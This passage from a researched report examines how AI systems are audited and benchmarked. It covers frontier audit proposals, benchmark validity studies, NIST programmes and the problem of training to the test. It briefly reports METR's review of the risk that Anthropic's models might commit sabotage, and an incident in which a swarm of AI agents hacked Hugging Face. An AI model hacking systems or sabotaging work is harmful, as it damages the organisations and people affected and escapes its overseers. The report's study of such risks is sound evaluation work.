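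The government could also do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing. The same framework relies on private assessors, who would have to build their profession from scratch. The Institute argues that with about five developers to assess, a government body could be faster. Brundage and colleagues think most governments would struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and they prefer private auditors under public oversight.

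A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The proposal has divided Anthropic from other large technology companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Four months is short for an audit interval, but at the pace METR measured, AI models' time horizon would still slightly more than double between assessments.

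International commitments are much vaguer. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that a safety group said the agreement could not be enforced effectively. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

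### Audits completed so far

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report among the first AAL-1 audits. The report assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees. This is more access than most outside evaluators get. However, METR did the review before the paper defined the levels, and three of the paper's authors work for METR. There doesn't seem to be a published audit at AAL-2 or above yet.

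Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

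METR has also completed an investigation at OpenAI that shows how much work deeper access can create. It examined how a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyse them, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit.

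METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it acknowledged were often unreliable. Auditors can test such agents by having people read a random sample of the transcripts and comparing their conclusions with the agents', using a statistic such as kappa. This would show how well the agents handle typical transcripts, but a small sample could easily miss the few that matter most.

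## Why agreed tests are scarce and how proposals would supply them

The proposal for frontier developers specifies how much evidence auditors need but not which tests they run, and most of the other cases have a similar gap. In the table, "fixed" means every tester must do the same thing, "partly" means a rule exists but leaves important choices to the tester or the company, and "open" means the tester or the company decides. Two of the nine cases involve a pair of frameworks, and each framework has its own row.

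| Case | Property | Data | Procedure | Metric | Uncertainty | Threshold | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit by Raji and colleagues | Open | Open | Partly | Partly | Open | Open | Company decides whether to launch |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | Fixed | Open | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly | Promises of repair |
| EU Digital Services Act | Partly | Open | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Negative opinion, no automatic fine |
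| New York City's hiring law | Fixed | Partly | Partly | Fixed | Open | Open | Employer publishes the ratio |
| Four-fifths rule at pymetrics | Fixed | Open | Open | Partly | Open | Fixed | Vendor seeks a fairer model or gives up |
| DNA software standard | Fixed | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly | Open | Laboratory decides; a judge may exclude evidence |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Partly | Open | Buyers may look elsewhere |
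| EU AI Act standards | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Fines, once the rules apply |
| AI Verify | Fixed | Open | Partly | Partly | Open | Open | Nothing |
| AILuminate | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Partly | Partly | Low grade |
| Frontier AI auditing | Partly | Open | Partly | Open | Partly | Open | Unfavourable report |

Only NIST's face recognition tests and AILuminate have fixed test data, and in both cases a single organisation keeps the data and runs every official test. No row in the table has a fully fixed statement of uncertainty. The size of the penalty also has little to do with the quality of the measurement. The AI Act's standards have the emptiest row, although *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers who breach their duties under the Act risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide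 turnover, whichever is higher.

### Acceptable error depends on use

The AI Act best illustrates this explanation. Its article on accuracy covers software that screens job applicants as well as AI in medical devices, and no single error rate could suit both.

New York City's law requires every auditor to calculate an impact ratio, although the city never agreed on an acceptable one. A law can therefore fix a metric without setting a threshold, so the variety of uses explains why thresholds are rare but not why eight of the eleven rows also lack a fixed metric.

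### Many properties lack a valid measure

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce risks to elections and public health, but there is no agreed way to measure those risks. Research on benchmarks for language models suggests that the problem extends far beyond these two areas.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. Then 29 experts checked the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was supposed to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its makers concluded.

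| Feature of the benchmark or paper | Share |
|---|---|
| Defines the property it measures | 78.2% |
| Definition is contested (of those that give one) | 47.8% |
| Reuses data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Tests that reuse exam questions can be easier than they look. Some mathematics exams ban calculators, so their questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on such questions is a poor measure of how well it handles larger numbers.

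The percentages in the table are approximate, because when two experts read the same paper, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Even so, 16% is so low that different reviewers would probably also have found statistical testing rare.

Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks mainly from the papers that introduced them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, instead ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same property, they should put the models in a similar order. Spearman's correlation expresses this as a number:

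ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Suppose one bias benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If a second ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the correlation is 0.8. If it instead ranks them 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the correlation is −0.3, and a buyer who wants the least biased model would get contradictory advice.

For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks of the same property were often close to zero or negative. The way a benchmark scores answers sometimes affected these correlations more than its subject did. Benchmarks on which a language model grades free-text answers tended to correlate with one another even when they were supposed to measure different properties.

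BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that it can't be determined from the text. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. This is a serious problem because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

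Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations don't prove that a benchmark is badly made, since bias may consist of several unrelated things. Some benchmarks also worked as their designers intended. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, so testers need a separate measure of excessive caution.

DNA analysis software is the strongest counterexample to this explanation. A laboratory can mix DNA from known donors, so it has the right answer for every sample, and false positives and false negatives are easy to define. Yet American laboratories still have no common test samples or common way of reporting errors.

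### Auditors lack access and data

Auditors of hiring tools in New York had this problem. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem across the field in 2022 and 2023. It catalogues 390 audit tools and reports on 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations.

More than 180 of the tools helped auditors choose or manage standards, and more than 110 helped them analyse performance. Only about a dozen provided controlled access to a company's models or data, and for-profit firms had built three-quarters of those. One auditor complained that companies usually let in only people willing to say nice things about the technology. Collecting data without permission was also risky. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated.

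Another weakness of the tools for standards was that they gave auditors very little they could run. They included 75 statements of principle and similar documents, which offered advice about what to value, but only 8% of tools in this category came with any code or data. Ojewale and colleagues found many of their interviewees through their own networks, mostly in North America. Some auditors have also gained better access since the study, so it is better evidence of what was missing in 2023 than of what is missing now.

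The pymetrics case shows that auditors need more than access. Two research teams had unusually good access and still formed quite different impressions of the models, partly because the second team tested each position separately. They could not have determined the right unit of analysis from more data.

### Systems change faster than standards

This explanation fits frontier AI best, because models can become too capable for a fixed set of questions before a standards body approves it. The EU's standards bodies adopted their first standard for the AI Act more than three years after the Commission's request.

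Rapid progress is a weak reason to have no common metric, though it is a good reason to replace test questions often. Face recognition has changed quickly too, and NIST still measures false matches and false non-matches. Problems with a test can also persist as models change. Desai and colleagues found similar patterns when they separately analyzed models released before and after October 2024.

### Those who pay gain from latitude

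X replaced FTI after a critical audit, which supports this explanation. A company that can choose both its auditor and its benchmarks has little reason to want a demanding common test.

A paying client doesn't always get a gentle report, as shown by an audit of Facebook that the German Marshall Fund describes in its paper on audit-washing. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, the company commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018. The auditors' final report, from July 2020, described some of its decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". But nobody had defined in advance what would count as failure or what the company would then have to do. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that Facebook would not make every change the auditors wanted. The audit wasn't specifically about algorithms, but an algorithmic audit without a standard would leave the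 company just as free to reject changes the auditors wanted.

The Netherlands Court of Audit is the clearest case against this explanation. The organisations it examines neither choose it nor pay it, yet it still didn't measure their algorithms' errors or bias. Some companies also benefit from common tests. Face recognition developers, for example, benefit from NIST's.

### Five routes to common tests

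No organisation has the job of collecting test data for the Dutch audits or the DNA laboratories, keeping it secret and replacing it when it gets old. This explains their shortage of agreed tests more simply than commercial pressure and rapid change, which explain very little of it. The main proposals differ a great deal in how much of this work they would cover.

| Route | Missing part it would supply | Who would maintain it | Main costs |
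|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for robustness audits | A list of choices that auditors must make and state | Nobody yet | Cheap to publish; unknown cost per audit |
| Official guidance on evaluation | Procedure and statement of uncertainty | NIST and similar institutes | Public staff; evaluators' time |
| Reference data held by a public body | Data, procedure, metric and uncertainty | The public body, with data providers | Collecting, labelling, securing and replacing data |
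| Accredited laboratories | Competent testers who follow the same procedure | Accreditation bodies | Fees and checks, which clients ultimately pay for |
| Tests in procurement | Threshold and consequence | The buyer | Testing by the buyer or bidders |

### Requirements for robustness audits

A robust system keeps working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change, for instance when fog obscures a camera. In October 2026 Owotogbe and colleagues published 44 requirements for auditing robustness. They derived 43 from a review of 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of the ratings. Their comments led to the 44th requirement, which covers models, data and services from outside suppliers.

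Two of the requirements sensibly call for standard metrics where these exist, so that results are comparable, and for tests and thresholds adapted to each field. For example, an auditor might add a stated amount of random noise to pictures and check whether an image classifier still labels 90% of them correctly. The auditor must record the 90% threshold, the amount of noise and the pictures used, but the requirements don't specify any of these. Two auditors could therefore meet all 44 requirements and still get results that can't be compared.

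The survey is also weaker evidence than the high level of agreement suggests. About four-fifths of the respondents had at most three years' experience assessing robustness, and only a third had done robustness auditing or assessment. Requirements such as clear scope and good data are easy to agree with. Many of the comments were requests for clearer wording or limits, and nobody has yet tested the requirements in a real audit.

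### NIST's guidance on evaluation

NIST's January draft on automated benchmarks is voluntary and covers choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. A companion NIST report covers how to state uncertainty, which none of the nine cases fully settles. It applies statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and finds that in many cases the statistical models measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

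The August TEVV-Athlon draft moves away from common tests by having each organisation design its own assessment. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests".

International guidance has similar gaps. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), NAAIMES has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya. Its first guidance, from July, doesn't cover adversarial testing, the special problems of evaluating AI agents, or how to build a new test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft that opened for comment on 24 November, adds guidance on uplift, which usually means how much AI helps people do things they couldn't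 do otherwise.

A public institute has no product to promote, but its government can change its priorities. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (March 2026) lists tasks that include publishing guidelines for federal agencies that evaluate AI and removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework for managing AI risk. A test of bias or misinformation that depended on one government could easily lose its support, so an international host would be safer for such tests.

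### Reference data held by a public body

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation comes closest to repeating what worked for face recognition. Under a road map from July (NIST, 2026), data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, such as recognising events in video, and developers submit models. NIST publishes the models' scores with the metric and a measure of uncertainty. These results would fill every column of the table except the threshold.

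The programme is still small. It started with three tests and results from a single model, though NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. The road map has no budget or dates for the later phases. NIST's *FAQs* on the programme warn that a model's results on the present tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones. An auditor of hiring tools would therefore need a test for hiring, which would require someone to provide applicants' records and reliable information about who was suitable.

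Computing is probably a small part of the cost. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on H200 chips for their whole study, which comes to about $3,150 at an assumed $3 an hour, excluding the researchers' time. Collecting and labelling realistic cases will usually cost much more, especially if doctors or lawyers have to do the labelling. Desai and colleagues also released their data, so the maker of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and check at little cost whether its results agree with those of existing benchmarks.

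### Accredited laboratories and procurement

Accreditation can show that a laboratory has competent staff and follows its procedures, but to find out whether laboratories get the same results, the accreditation body also has to give them the same samples. Suppose five laboratories test one hiring tool on identical records and report that it finds 90%, 91%, 90%, 92% and 74% of the qualified applicants. The fifth laboratory probably made a mistake or used different settings. If each had chosen its own records, nobody could tell whether the laboratory or the data caused the difference.

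This approach would suit DNA analysis particularly well, because one supplier could send the same mixtures to every laboratory. The approach would add little where accreditation doesn't require a common test, as in Singapore's scheme for AI testing firms. An overseer of auditors could check their independence, but it would also be limited where no common test is required.

Procurement can supply a limit and a consequence for exceeding it, which the other routes leave out. A passport office, for example, knows what it will use photo-checking software for, so it can set a maximum rate of wrongful rejections for each age group and skin tone and refuse to buy software that exceeds it. Bidders would have a strong reason to take part, and the office could publish the results for other buyers.

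However, buyers don't always share the interests of the people a system affects. British police chiefs, for example, abandoned a stricter face recognition threshold after forces complained about losing leads. A procurement test therefore needs limits that the buyer can't quietly relax after signing the contract. Procurement also does little for people, such as job applicants, who deal only with private companies, unless large employers or insurers make similar demands.

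### Training to the test

The most serious objection to a fixed battery of tests is that developers will learn to pass it without improving their systems. This can happen even without cheating. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and tests them on the same 400 questions. Chance gives each score a standard error of two percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score nearly 84% on average. The developer releases that version and reports an improvement of almost four points, but it would still answer only about 80% of new questions correctly.

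Bean and colleagues warn that the same thing happens across a field when many developers work on one popular benchmark. The developers keep the techniques that raise its score, and these gradually fit the benchmark better than the ability it is supposed to measure. Models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, than on the original questions. Some models had probably seen the originals, or close copies, in training.

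A battery of tests can also narrow what auditors look for, as New York's formula does by leaving out age and disability. Some practitioners in the robustness survey shared this concern and wanted common metrics without being required to use identical tools or methods everywhere.

Hidden questions that change regularly reduce the first problem. A developer can't train on questions it hasn't seen, and selecting the luckiest version on one set gives no advantage on the next. The difficulty is that a new set may be harder, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. Testers can correct for this with a simple model that Desai and colleagues also used:

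Probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A system with an ability of 1 would correctly answer 73% of questions with a difficulty of 0, but 50% of questions with a difficulty of 1. Its score would fall by 23 percentage points although its ability is the same. Testers can put both sets of questions on one scale by keeping some hidden questions from one year to the next.

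Auditors also need time for open-ended inquiry, because rotation doesn't stop them from checking only what the battery covers. A regulator could require them to spend perhaps a third of their hours looking for failures outside the battery, and to publish any new kinds of failure they find. The organisation that maintains the battery could then add questions about the most important ones to the next version. This costs more than running the battery alone, and the results of the open-ended part won't be comparable between auditors. But it would preserve the main advantage of an open-ended investigation while producing some numbers that buyers and regulators can compare.

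Keeping a test secret doesn't make it valid. A secret version of BBQ would still reward good reasoning more than lack of bias, and outsiders would find this harder to discover because they couldn't read the questions. An organisation that runs a secret test should therefore publish retired questions, along with each system's answers, so that other researchers can check what the scores measured.
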